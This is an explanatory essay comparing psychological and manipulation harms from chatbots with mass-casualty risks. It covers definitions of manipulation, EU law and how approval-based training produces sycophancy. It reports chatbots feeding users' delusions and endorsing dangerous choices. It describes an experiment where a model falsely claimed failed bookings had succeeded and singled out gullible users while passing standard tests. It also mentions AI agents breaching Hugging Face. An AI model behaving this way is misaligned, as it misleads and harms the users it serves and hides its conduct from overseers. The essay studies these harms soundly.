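# Psychological and influence-based harms from AI, and why they rank below physical catastrophe

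## The two kinds of risk being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause psychological and influence-based harms through what they tell or show people. Psychological harm means lasting damage, not passing upset, to a person's mental health, emotional life or ability to judge and choose. Influence-based harm is a broader term for any harm that results from an AI system changing what people believe, want or do. Researchers and AI companies often weigh these harms against mass-casualty risks, the risks of an event that kills or gravely injures many people at once. The companies' published safety rules generally give mass-casualty risks more weight.

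### A delusion and a pathogen

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi for his son, he told CTV News. The conversation turned to the nature of mathematics and reality. The chatbot soon told him that he had created a new framework for understanding the world, and later that his mathematics could break encryption, according to NPR's account in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). When Brooks asked whether he sounded delusional, it replied, "Not even remotely crazy", as quoted in Toronto Life. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, DT Next's reprint of the original New York Times report, says he asked for a reality check more than 50 times in 300 hours of conversation over 21 days.

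Brooks contacted government authorities in the United States and Canada to warn them of nonexistent security threats. Nobody responded, and he began to have doubts. He then took the claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him that they were impossible. Brooks had no prior history of mental illness. He told NPR that he had suicidal thoughts afterwards. He is now in therapy and has sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

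The pathogen case is a scenario that safety teams plan against, and it has no named victim. Someone with a little technical training who wants to kill people asks a chatbot how to make a virus. The model supplies a procedure, explains why the cell cultures keep dying and suggests what to order next. After some months, the person has a working pathogen. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published safety rules, raises the concern that such help would make biological or chemical terror attacks by small groups more likely and more frequent.

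*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how much AI models help novices with laboratory work. For eight weeks, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory, without teaching or protocols, on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube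 as their most helpful resource.

That result is more than a year old, and models have improved a lot since. At least one finding also points the other way. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, cites a study in which models without safeguards gave substantial help with tasks used as stand-ins for acquiring a biological weapon.

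The harm to Brooks is documented in a transcript of over a million words and in the OECD's public incident monitor, under the heading *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025). The harm from the pathogen is only projected, but OpenAI thinks a novel agent of the most dangerous class could cause millions of deaths. Psychological harm is not small in total either if it affects even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 700 million a week by the time Bengio and colleagues wrote.

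### A grid of harms

Psychological and influence-based harms differ in who gets hurt, a single user or a whole population, and in where they start. They can start with a person who intends harm, with a company's decisions about its product, or with tendencies that a model picked up in training.

| | A person does it deliberately | Product design leads to it | The model's own tendencies lead to it |
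|---|---|---|---|
| **One user** | A fraudster uses AI-written messages to talk someone into sending money | A companion app built to maximise engagement leaves its user dependent on it | A chatbot that agrees too readily confirms a user's delusion |
| **A population** | A political group spreads extremist views with AI-written posts | Advertising inside chatbot answers steers what millions of people buy, without their noticing | An unintended slant in an AI writing assistant pushes many users' opinions the same way |

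The evidence of harm is better for single users than for populations. Bengio and colleagues cite documented cases of AI-assisted fraud, dependence on companion apps, and delusions after long chatbot use. Political actors have also tried to sway opinion with AI, but when AI companies investigated such campaigns, they found little sign that people shared the content widely. Sponsored content has begun to appear in chatbot conversations, but it isn't yet known whether it harms anyone. The writing assistant example comes from an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media for five minutes with suggestions from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. Their beliefs shifted by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. A model that had acquired a bias by accident could presumably have the same effect on far more people.

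Safety researchers call deliberate harm by a person *misuse*, and they call it *misalignment* when a model's goals or habits differ from what its developers intended. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of what is true or good for them, is an everyday example of misalignment. Harm from product design has no equally settled name and is easily left out of official lists. In its safety framework, OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models, which it describes as two of the main ways a risk can arise. It has no matching safeguards for its own commercial choices.

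Something similar holds for the Model Spec, OpenAI's public statement of how its models should behave, which the company revised in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, compares the old and new lists of sources of risk. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions, which the revision replaced with manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. A companion app from an outside firm might fall under harmful developer instructions, but it is harder to place an OpenAI chatbot that works as designed and still leaves people worse off. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the revised Model Spec asks models to help users make their own decisions, so OpenAI does address the subject, though in a different document.

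Real cases can also fit several columns. Brooks's delusion fits best under the model's own tendencies, but they were probably not the only cause. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who read the whole Brooks transcript. Adler said such episodes probably come from a mixture of product design, model tendencies, the way some people talk to chatbots, and the support that companies provide. By his account, OpenAI already had software that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but the signal led to no action. When Brooks wrote to the company's support staff, they sent him advice about personalisation settings. The sycophancy may also stem from a training decision, since Bengio and colleagues warn that training models on people's ratings of their answers can reward them for manipulating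 users.

### Where the borders run

Fraud, privacy loss and offensive content count here only when they cause harm by changing someone's mind. If a criminal clones a relative's voice to ask for money, the fraud counts because a victim who pays has acted on a false belief. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. Using AI-written malware to empty the victim's account does not count, because the thief doesn't persuade anyone. Leaked chat logs are a privacy loss, but they count only if someone uses the details to write a message that plays on the victim's fears. Some synthetic content, above all child sexual abuse material, does grave harm even when every viewer knows it is synthetic. That harm needs urgent attention, but it falls outside this category because it does not depend on anyone's judgement failing.

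The line between psychological and physical harm is much less clear. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies this and has blamed his misuse of ChatGPT for any harm the product may have contributed to, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. If his parents are right, a conversation with ChatGPT caused his death by affecting his state of mind.

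A lawsuit over the death of a 31-year-old programmer with severe epilepsy is harder to classify. She wanted to cut down her anti-seizure drug because she felt it slowed her speech and thinking. ChatGPT drew up schedules for stopping it within weeks and approved of her hiding the plan from her doctor, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, a Russian account of New York Times reporting. She died in February 2026, officially of sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an earlier version of ChatGPT. Wrong medical information alone would be an ordinary reliability failure, but this case looks much more like influence. She had told the chatbot at least 158 times that coming off the drug worried her, and when she asked near the end about taking it again, it told her to hold out.

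People other than the user can die too. The widow of one of the two men killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT enabled the attack. All of these are claims in lawsuits, and a court may find that the chatbot made no difference. But they show that the risks can't be sorted into harm to minds and harm to bodies. Mass-casualty risks are different because a single event hurts a great many people.

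### The vocabulary of frontier safety

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The models that Hong and colleagues tested in 2025 were frontier models then but no longer are.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most of the rules are still voluntary. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The April 2025 version, which leaves out persuasion, may therefore change.

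A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a framework requires extra safeguards. OpenAI has two. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, and it then needs adequate safeguards before release. It reaches "Critical" when it introduces a new kind of danger without ready precedent, and it then needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

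Developers sometimes act on biological risks before they have proof that a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a model with extra protections because they could not rule out that it would help novices make biological weapons.

*CBRN* refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents. Biology gets most of the attention. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones because it considers biological risks potentially more severe. It treats nuclear and radiological risks as a research topic, partly because nobody can study them fully without classified information.

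*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something, compared with the tools available without it. The measured uplift depends on which tools are used for comparison. Hong and colleagues used ordinary internet access in 2025. OpenAI's threshold for novices uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the spread of rival chatbots cannot make a new model's contribution look smaller. Uplift is hard to measure even in biology, where weapons treaties and national security law push researchers towards harmless stand-in tasks. Delusions are harder still to study, because no ethics board would let a researcher randomly assign people to a conversation designed to make them delusional. Ethical concerns also limit realistic tests of manipulation. Much of the psychological side therefore has no close equivalent of the trial that Hong and colleagues ran.

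The people who treat psychological and influence-based harms as less urgent than physical catastrophe are mostly those who write and apply safety frameworks. A family suing over a son's death ranks these harms differently, and a legislator or a psychiatrist may too. The questions to settle are how bad these harms are, why people in frontier safety treat them as less urgent, and whether that ranking is justified.

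## What separates manipulation from persuasion

A surgeon who convinces a patient to have an operation and a fraudster who convinces her to hand over her savings both change what she does, but nearly everyone would call only the fraudster a manipulator. Chatbots produce cases that are harder to classify, and philosophers, AI researchers and lawmakers classify them differently. The number of influence-based harms someone finds therefore depends partly on how they define manipulation.

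### Persuasion, deception and coercion

*Rational persuasion* changes someone's mind with honest reasons that the person can weigh. *Coercion* cuts down a person's options until only one is acceptable, as a robber does with a gun. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that the victim still chooses rationally from what is left. *Manipulation* bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it.

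*Deception* means intentionally causing someone to believe what the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues treat it as a special case of manipulation. A person can deceive without lying. For example, someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can list real recent crashes and leave the friend with a badly wrong idea of the danger. People can also be manipulated without believing anything false, such as when they give in to guilt.

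*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines both rationally persuasive and manipulative AI output as likely to convince people to shape, reinforce or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Rationally persuasive output does this with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulative output exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to "subvert or degrade" how the person makes decisions.

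A single conversation can contain both persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach, for example, might cite the proven health benefits of exercise and also shame the client about his body. On one account, a sound argument also has to be intelligible to the listener, so burying a layperson in technical terms is manipulation that only looks like rational persuasion.

### Three philosophical accounts

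The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration, emotional blackmail and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement). A good definition of manipulation should cover most of these but exclude harmless things such as dressing up for a job interview.

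One old definition, that manipulation bypasses reason, is too narrow. It would best fit subliminal advertising, if that worked as well as its reputation suggests, but it leaves out guilt trips, because the target thinks the matter over before giving in. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then covers graphic pictures of what smoking does to people.

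Massimo Renzo replies that manipulators use a person's reasoning rather than bypass it. They intentionally interfere with the person's efforts to respond to the reasons they have, so that the person falls short. On this account, the smoking pictures would not be manipulative, since they help people respond to a reason that applies to them. It is less clear which reasons matter, because a person's own goals, long-term interests and moral duties can conflict. Noggle thinks accounts of this type are hard to judge until someone settles that question.

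Noggle's 1996 account starts from the idea that beliefs, desires and emotions can each go wrong in their own way. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. Manipulation is the attempt to make someone fall short of these ideals as the influencer sees them. Iago manipulates Othello because he knows that the jealousy he stirs up has no basis. If he had sincerely believed in the affair, he would have been mistaken, not manipulative. Other philosophers, including Jason Hanna, would judge by whether the resulting belief or feeling is actually faulty, whatever the influencer thinks. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's account the most significant recent attempt to clarify the concept.

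Nagging is a problem for both versions. A teenager who nags her father for a new phone needn't give him any false belief or misplaced emotion. In 2025 Noggle answered that this kind of pressure also works by causing a mistake, because the father buys the phone against his better judgement, a failure philosophers call *akrasia*. That seems right for some fathers, but others may reasonably decide that ending the nagging is worth the cost of the phone.

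Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions, and the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware. The definition fits digital products well, since few users know how a feed or a chatbot arrives at what it shows them. Guilt trips and nagging are again counterexamples, because they are hard to miss.

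One reply to this is that manipulators hide their motives, even if their tactics are open. But the nagging teenager hides neither. Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and don't assent to it are victims of coercion, not manipulation. That fits badly with the usual meaning of coercion, because the father can still say no. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, make a weaker claim. They use covertness as a rough proxy for manipulation because they expect more covertness to mean more manipulation on average, and they warn that the proxy fails for emotional tactics.

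Some philosophers have given up on a single definition. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen each argue that manipulation is a loose cluster of features, such as deceptiveness, pressure and playing on weaknesses, none of them essential. Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it is often enough to name the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. This is probably the most useful approach for reading chatbot transcripts, because a reviewer can record a false claim, an appeal to guilt or an undisclosed sponsor without first deciding whether Noggle or Susser was right.

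### Can a system without clear intentions manipulate?

All three accounts were developed to describe manipulation by people, and in their standard forms they require intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever makes people stay longer. It could easily settle on tactics that would count as manipulation if a designer had chosen them, but no one did, and it is doubtful that the algorithm intends anything.

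One could insist on intent and conclude that machines never manipulate, or drop the requirement altogether, but Noggle expects many people to dislike both answers. Several positions fall in between, and some draw on human cases, such as small children, who can manipulate their parents before they can form complicated plans. Marcia Baron argues that manipulation takes only the aim of getting one's way, combined with recklessness about how, and that manipulators needn't be aware of that aim. Michael Klenk goes further and defines manipulation as a kind of carelessness. On his account, which fits engagement algorithms very well, someone manipulates by using a method of influence with no regard for whether it reveals any reasons to the other person.

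Carroll and colleagues approach the problem as engineers and split it into four properties, which they call incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram, a graph linking a system's decisions, the things those decisions affect, and the reward. Suppose a recommender shows a user the posts $a_x$ at time $x$ and is rewarded in training for total engagement over many sessions. The posts affect the user's later state of mind $s_{x+k}$, which affects the later reward $r_{x+k}$. Because this path from action to reward runs through the user's state of mind, the system has an incentive to change that state. It may never act on the incentive, for example because it had too little training to discover how.

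A system has *intent*, in this sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Using the word this way implies nothing about consciousness, and designers remain responsible. One possible test is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence. A chatbot that switched to guilt whenever flattery stopped working would look much more like a planner than one that flattered everybody regardless. There is no agreed way to measure intent, which is a good argument for leaving it out of a definition of manipulation. The argument for keeping it is that a system trying random actions in training might stumble on a harmful, covert tactic once, and calling that manipulation seems too broad.

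*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. It is hard to say exactly what they must be unaware of, because hardly anyone understands how a language model was trained. Asking people whether a system influenced them may also nudge them towards answering yes.

Under one definition of harm, an action harms someone if the person would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply this definition, researchers have to estimate what the person would have believed or done without the action, which is difficult because people's opinions drift anyway. Deciding which changes count as harmful is also a political question, particularly if the beliefs are political.

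El-Sayed and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by defining manipulative output instead of manipulative systems. Their definition requires neither secrecy nor intent, even though Susser is a co-author. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that courts could attribute an intention to an AI system based on the aims of its designers or user, or on the product's purpose. Alternatively, they could ask only whether the effect was foreseeable, as they do in negligence cases. Foreseeability seems the best of these tests for counting harms. A company that trains a companion app to maximise time spent in the app can foresee that it will learn to keep people from leaving, whatever goes on inside the model.

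### Harm from the process and harm from the outcome

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm from influence. *Process harm* is the damage that manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy or ability to judge. *Outcome harm* is any bad result of the person's changed beliefs or behaviour. On their view, manipulation always involves some process harm, whether or not the outcome is bad. Rational persuasion involves no process harm but can still lead to outcome harm. For example, an AI system might use only good evidence to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and the person might then develop an eating disorder.

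Some researchers want more work on the process by which AI influences people. AI companies have mostly policed outcomes, for example by banning content that encourages self-harm. This works when the danger is obvious, but outcomes depend heavily on the person. Encouragement to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. The researchers also expect manipulation to cause bad outcomes fairly often, since people whose judgement is impaired tend to make worse choices.

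The argument is weakest in claiming that the process is harmful in itself. Most philosophers think manipulation is at least presumptively wrong, even when it helps the target. In Noggle's example, a man manipulates a friend out of returning to an abusive partner. He probably did the right thing, but an honest way of doing it would have been better. Sophie Gibert argues instead that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Sarah Buss points out that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that courtship is hard to imagine without some manipulation.

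Even if Gibert and Buss are mistaken, a wrong isn't automatically a serious harm. One manipulative sentence that a user shrugs off may wrong that user slightly, but it does no lasting damage to anyone's mental health or judgement. Thousands of such sentences over several months might do lasting damage, and that damage could be measured.

### Four test cases

In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 try to talk people out of conspiracy theories they believed. According to Bengio and colleagues, 2,190 participants had three-turn conversations with the model, and belief fell by 16.5 percentage points. The effect persisted two months later. One participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. GPT-4 replied that the steel didn't need to melt, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius and jet fuel can burn at up to 1,000.

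The reply is rational persuasion on nearly every account, since it gives a relevant fact that the participant can look up. The researchers had instructed the model to reduce the belief, so part of the influence was hidden from any participant who didn't know this. But Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum also require the manipulator to exploit a weakness, and giving someone a fact about steel doesn't exploit one. The conversation would count as manipulation only under the strictest proposals, which treat all intentional influence as manipulative. Carroll and colleagues object that a maths tutoring system would then be manipulative too, because its whole purpose is to change what students believe.

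Suppose a chatbot wins a debate about immigration by making forty factual claims in a few minutes, eight of them false. If the model in some sense represents those eight as false and uses them anyway, this is plain deception. If it simply gets them wrong, Noggle (1996) would class this as an honest mistake, however misled the user is. Klenk would still call it manipulation if the system was built to win and nothing in it checked whether the claims were true.

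For El-Sayed and colleagues, the false claims are misrepresentation regardless of what produced them, and the only other question is whether they are likely to degrade the user's decision-making. They probably are, because nobody can check forty claims during a conversation. For the same reason, it is doubtful that forty true claims would be entirely rational persuasion. The user would be giving in to the number of claims, much as a layperson may give in to technical jargon.

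**Flattery without an aim.** A chatbot that praises every business plan it sees, without trying to sell anything or having any plan for the user, isn't manipulative under definitions that require intention. Carroll and colleagues contrast accidental behaviour with a deliberate, systematic pattern, which doesn't settle the matter because habitual flattery is systematic but not deliberate. Training may well have created an incentive to flatter, if the model was rewarded for answers that people liked. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy among the features that build trust and so make people easier to persuade, for good or ill. Under their definition, praise is manipulative once it is likely to convince the user of something by exploiting a bias in a way that impairs judgement. Praising someone's haiku doesn't meet that standard, but telling Allan Brooks that he was "not even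 remotely crazy" very plausibly did.

A user types goodnight, and the companion app replies that it will be lonely and begs him to stay. This is hard to explain as hidden influence, because he can see the tactic, unless what is hidden is the company's motive of keeping him in the app. It isn't coercion, since he can close the app. Noggle's newer account fits the case best, because a user who has decided to sleep but stays up out of guilt has acted against his own judgement.

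An AI system's claim to be lonely may also be deceptive. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems have no emotions or bonds with people, so such a claim gives a false impression. They also name expressions of emotional dependence on the user as one way of building attachment. The harm on any one night is tiny. *Manipulation and the AI Act* makes the same point about online platforms in general, where someone who stays longer than intended may miss the chance to do the laundry, but the losses can add up to years.

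### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban also depends on significant harm. A related provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which could matter for companion apps that children use.

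A provider can breach this article without aiming to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough, but the word "purposefully" seems to require that the technique itself be intentional. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman read the word as separating systems that manipulate on purpose from those that do so incidentally. On that reading, flattery with no manipulative purpose would probably be legal under this article even if it had terrible effects.

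Under *Recital 29*, part of the Act's preamble, significant harm includes "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on physical health, psychological health or financial interests. Psychological harm therefore counts even without physical injury. The European Commission announced its guidelines on the bans in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss's summary of them, *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the harm must be reasonably likely but need not have happened yet.

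The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says these bans are meant to protect people's ability to make autonomous decisions. That purpose concerns how people are influenced, but the law applies only if serious harm is also likely. A companion app whose pleading occasionally made users lose half an hour of sleep would probably not be banned, but it might be if the pleading were likely to push isolated users into depression.

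### What each definition would count

Bengio and colleagues report that many experts define manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. After rational persuasion, by contrast, people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Bengio and colleagues also note that researchers disagree about how to draw this line in practice. Google DeepMind uses a narrower definition. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes harmful manipulation as exploiting emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices, so both the method and the result have to be bad. A plain reading of these definitions gives the following results for the four cases.

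| | Bengio and colleagues | El-Sayed and colleagues | King | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence against a conspiracy theory** | No | No | No | No |
| **Argument with some false claims** | Yes, if winning counts as a goal | Yes, if likely to impair judgement | Only if it tricks the user into a harmful choice | Only if significant harm is likely |
| **Flattery without an aim** | No, because there is no goal | Yes, if likely to convince and impair judgement | Only if it leads to a harmful choice | Doubtful, because it isn't purposeful |
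| **Companion that pleads** | Doubtful, because the tactic is open | Yes | Only if staying is a harmful choice | Only if significant harm is likely |

El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would produce by far the largest count. It is also the easiest to apply, because reviewers can work from transcripts without finding out what happened to the user afterwards. King's team similarly counted manipulative tactics in experimental conversations, a measure it calls propensity, and separately measured whether the model changed anyone's mind. However, a raw count of tactics would group a single night's pleading with three weeks of feeding someone's delusion, and it would indicate little about severity unless someone also graded the cases.

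Definitions of manipulation that require a harmful result produce smaller counts, which are easier to compare with injuries and deaths. But applying them means showing that the person would have chosen differently without the AI system, which is hard when the influence was slow. These definitions also leave out manipulation that did no damage, which safety teams would want to know about for the same reason that airlines record near misses.

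A definition of manipulation that strictly requires a goal excludes a chatbot that confirms a delusion only because it tends to agree with users. It would therefore leave out some of the best-documented cases of harm to individual users. Bengio and colleagues apply the requirement less strictly, and discuss dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs as unintended manipulative effects.

None of the four definitions covers the dieter who developed an eating disorder after hearing only good evidence. Nobody manipulated her, but an AI system harmed her by changing what she did. Counts of manipulation will therefore leave out some influence-based harm, and nobody knows how much.

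## Psychological harm to people who use chatbots

Chatbots can harm their users in several ways, and evidence of one harm is little help in assessing the others. For example, a user may be unable to fall asleep without saying goodnight to a companion app, yet hold no false beliefs. It is also possible to feel better than ever while having delusions.

### Five outcomes

*Distress* means fear, sadness or shame during or after a conversation. Most distress passes, and it counts as psychological harm only when it lasts. *Self-harm* here includes suicidal thoughts and plans as well as acts. A chatbot might contribute to self-harm by encouraging it or by missing warning signs that a friend would have caught.

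*Emotional dependence* is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that the user finds hard to reduce and that displaces other relationships. Long hours of use alone don't show dependence, since many people use ChatGPT all day for work. *AI-associated delusions* are fixed false beliefs that arise or worsen during long chatbot use. People often call them "AI psychosis", which isn't a diagnosis.

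*Loss of independent judgement* is the hardest of the five to define. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, offers a usable definition: people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. On this definition, losing a skill is not in itself a harm. A person who can't navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered in this sense, though she may be if she can't decide whether she was rude to her sister without asking a chatbot.

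One person can suffer several of these harms at once. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He survived, but on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

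### How training on approval produces sycophancy

Sycophancy probably comes largely from how developers train chatbots. A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it using people's reactions to its answers. In a common version, the developer trains a second model, called a *preference model*, to predict which answers people will like. The chatbot produces answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely.

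Training a chatbot on human ratings can produce flattery even if nobody wants it. If people pick the agreeable answer slightly more often than they should, and the question reveals what the user thinks, the chatbot can reliably score well by agreeing. Most of these ratings also capture only short-term preferences, as Sharma and colleagues point out. A user may, for example, give a high rating to bad advice about quitting a job because it feels excellent at the time.

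Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on this process in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or down. The researchers retrained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle.

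In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved of answers that supported the idea. Within a few training cycles, the model was encouraging them to do it. In another setting, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it mentioned the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

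Most real users wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model still learned to identify those users from cues in what it knew about them, and it behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual, which makes sense if a model misbehaves with so few users.

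The researchers made the 2% easier to identify than they would be in real life. The background information implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and described the others as independent. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot trained this way will learn to identify such users if they reveal these traits, but it can't show how often that happens in a product.

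A milder version reached the public on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI explained, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Futurism adds that OpenAI had ignored expert testers' reports about the model's behaviour. In an earlier statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

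This is OpenAI's own account of training that outsiders can't inspect, but it closely matches what Williams and colleagues had warned about. Withdrawing the update didn't end the problem. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT about pi in May, after the withdrawal had begun.

Ordinary preference models may contribute less to the problem than raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited a model to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used one of Anthropic's preference models to choose among them. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of chosen replies that were disempowering. So on these prompts the preference model didn't favor disempowering replies, but it also didn't correct the chatbot's existing tendency to give them.

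Training a chatbot to sound friendlier can also lead to the same behaviour. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the answers to sound warmer while keeping the content. They then tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The abstract gives a rise in errors of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise was 7.4 points on plain questions, 11 when the user also stated a wrong belief, and 11.9 when the user mentioned being sad.

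Training three of the models on curt answers instead didn't produce a comparable loss of accuracy, so the warmth itself is probably responsible. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests wouldn't notice the change. However, the researchers trained only for warmth, and a company that also rewarded accuracy might avoid some of the loss.

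Sycophancy extends beyond one company's bad update. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports tests of 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where the community had condemned the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The researchers report similar results with judgements from paid online workers.

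### How agreement can build a false belief

Suppose a man thinks there's a 5% chance that he has made a mathematical discovery. He describes it to a chatbot, which agrees that he has. He treats the agreement as modest evidence, about twice as likely if the idea is right as if it's wrong. Statisticians call this a *likelihood ratio* of 2. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, then has him multiply his odds by 2 each time the chatbot agrees:

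$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 2^{n}$$

A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. Six agreements, each doubling the odds, bring them to 64 to 19, or a probability of about 77%. His estimate rises through roughly 10%, 17%, 30%, 46% and 63% along the way, and no single step looks reckless.

His arithmetic is correct, but he used the wrong ratio. A ratio of 2 would suit an adviser who endorses 80% of good ideas and 40% of bad ones. A chatbot that always agrees endorses 100% of both, so the ratio is 1, and his estimate should stay at 5% however many times it agrees. Even with a real adviser he would be overcounting, because asking the same person the same question six times doesn't give him six independent opinions.

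A user can't tell from within a conversation whether a chatbot agrees because they are right or because it agrees with everything, since the words are the same in both cases. They can test this by presenting the opposite idea in a fresh conversation and seeing whether the chatbot agrees with that too. Asking "are you sure?" is a much weaker test. Brooks asked repeatedly, and the chatbot reassured him.

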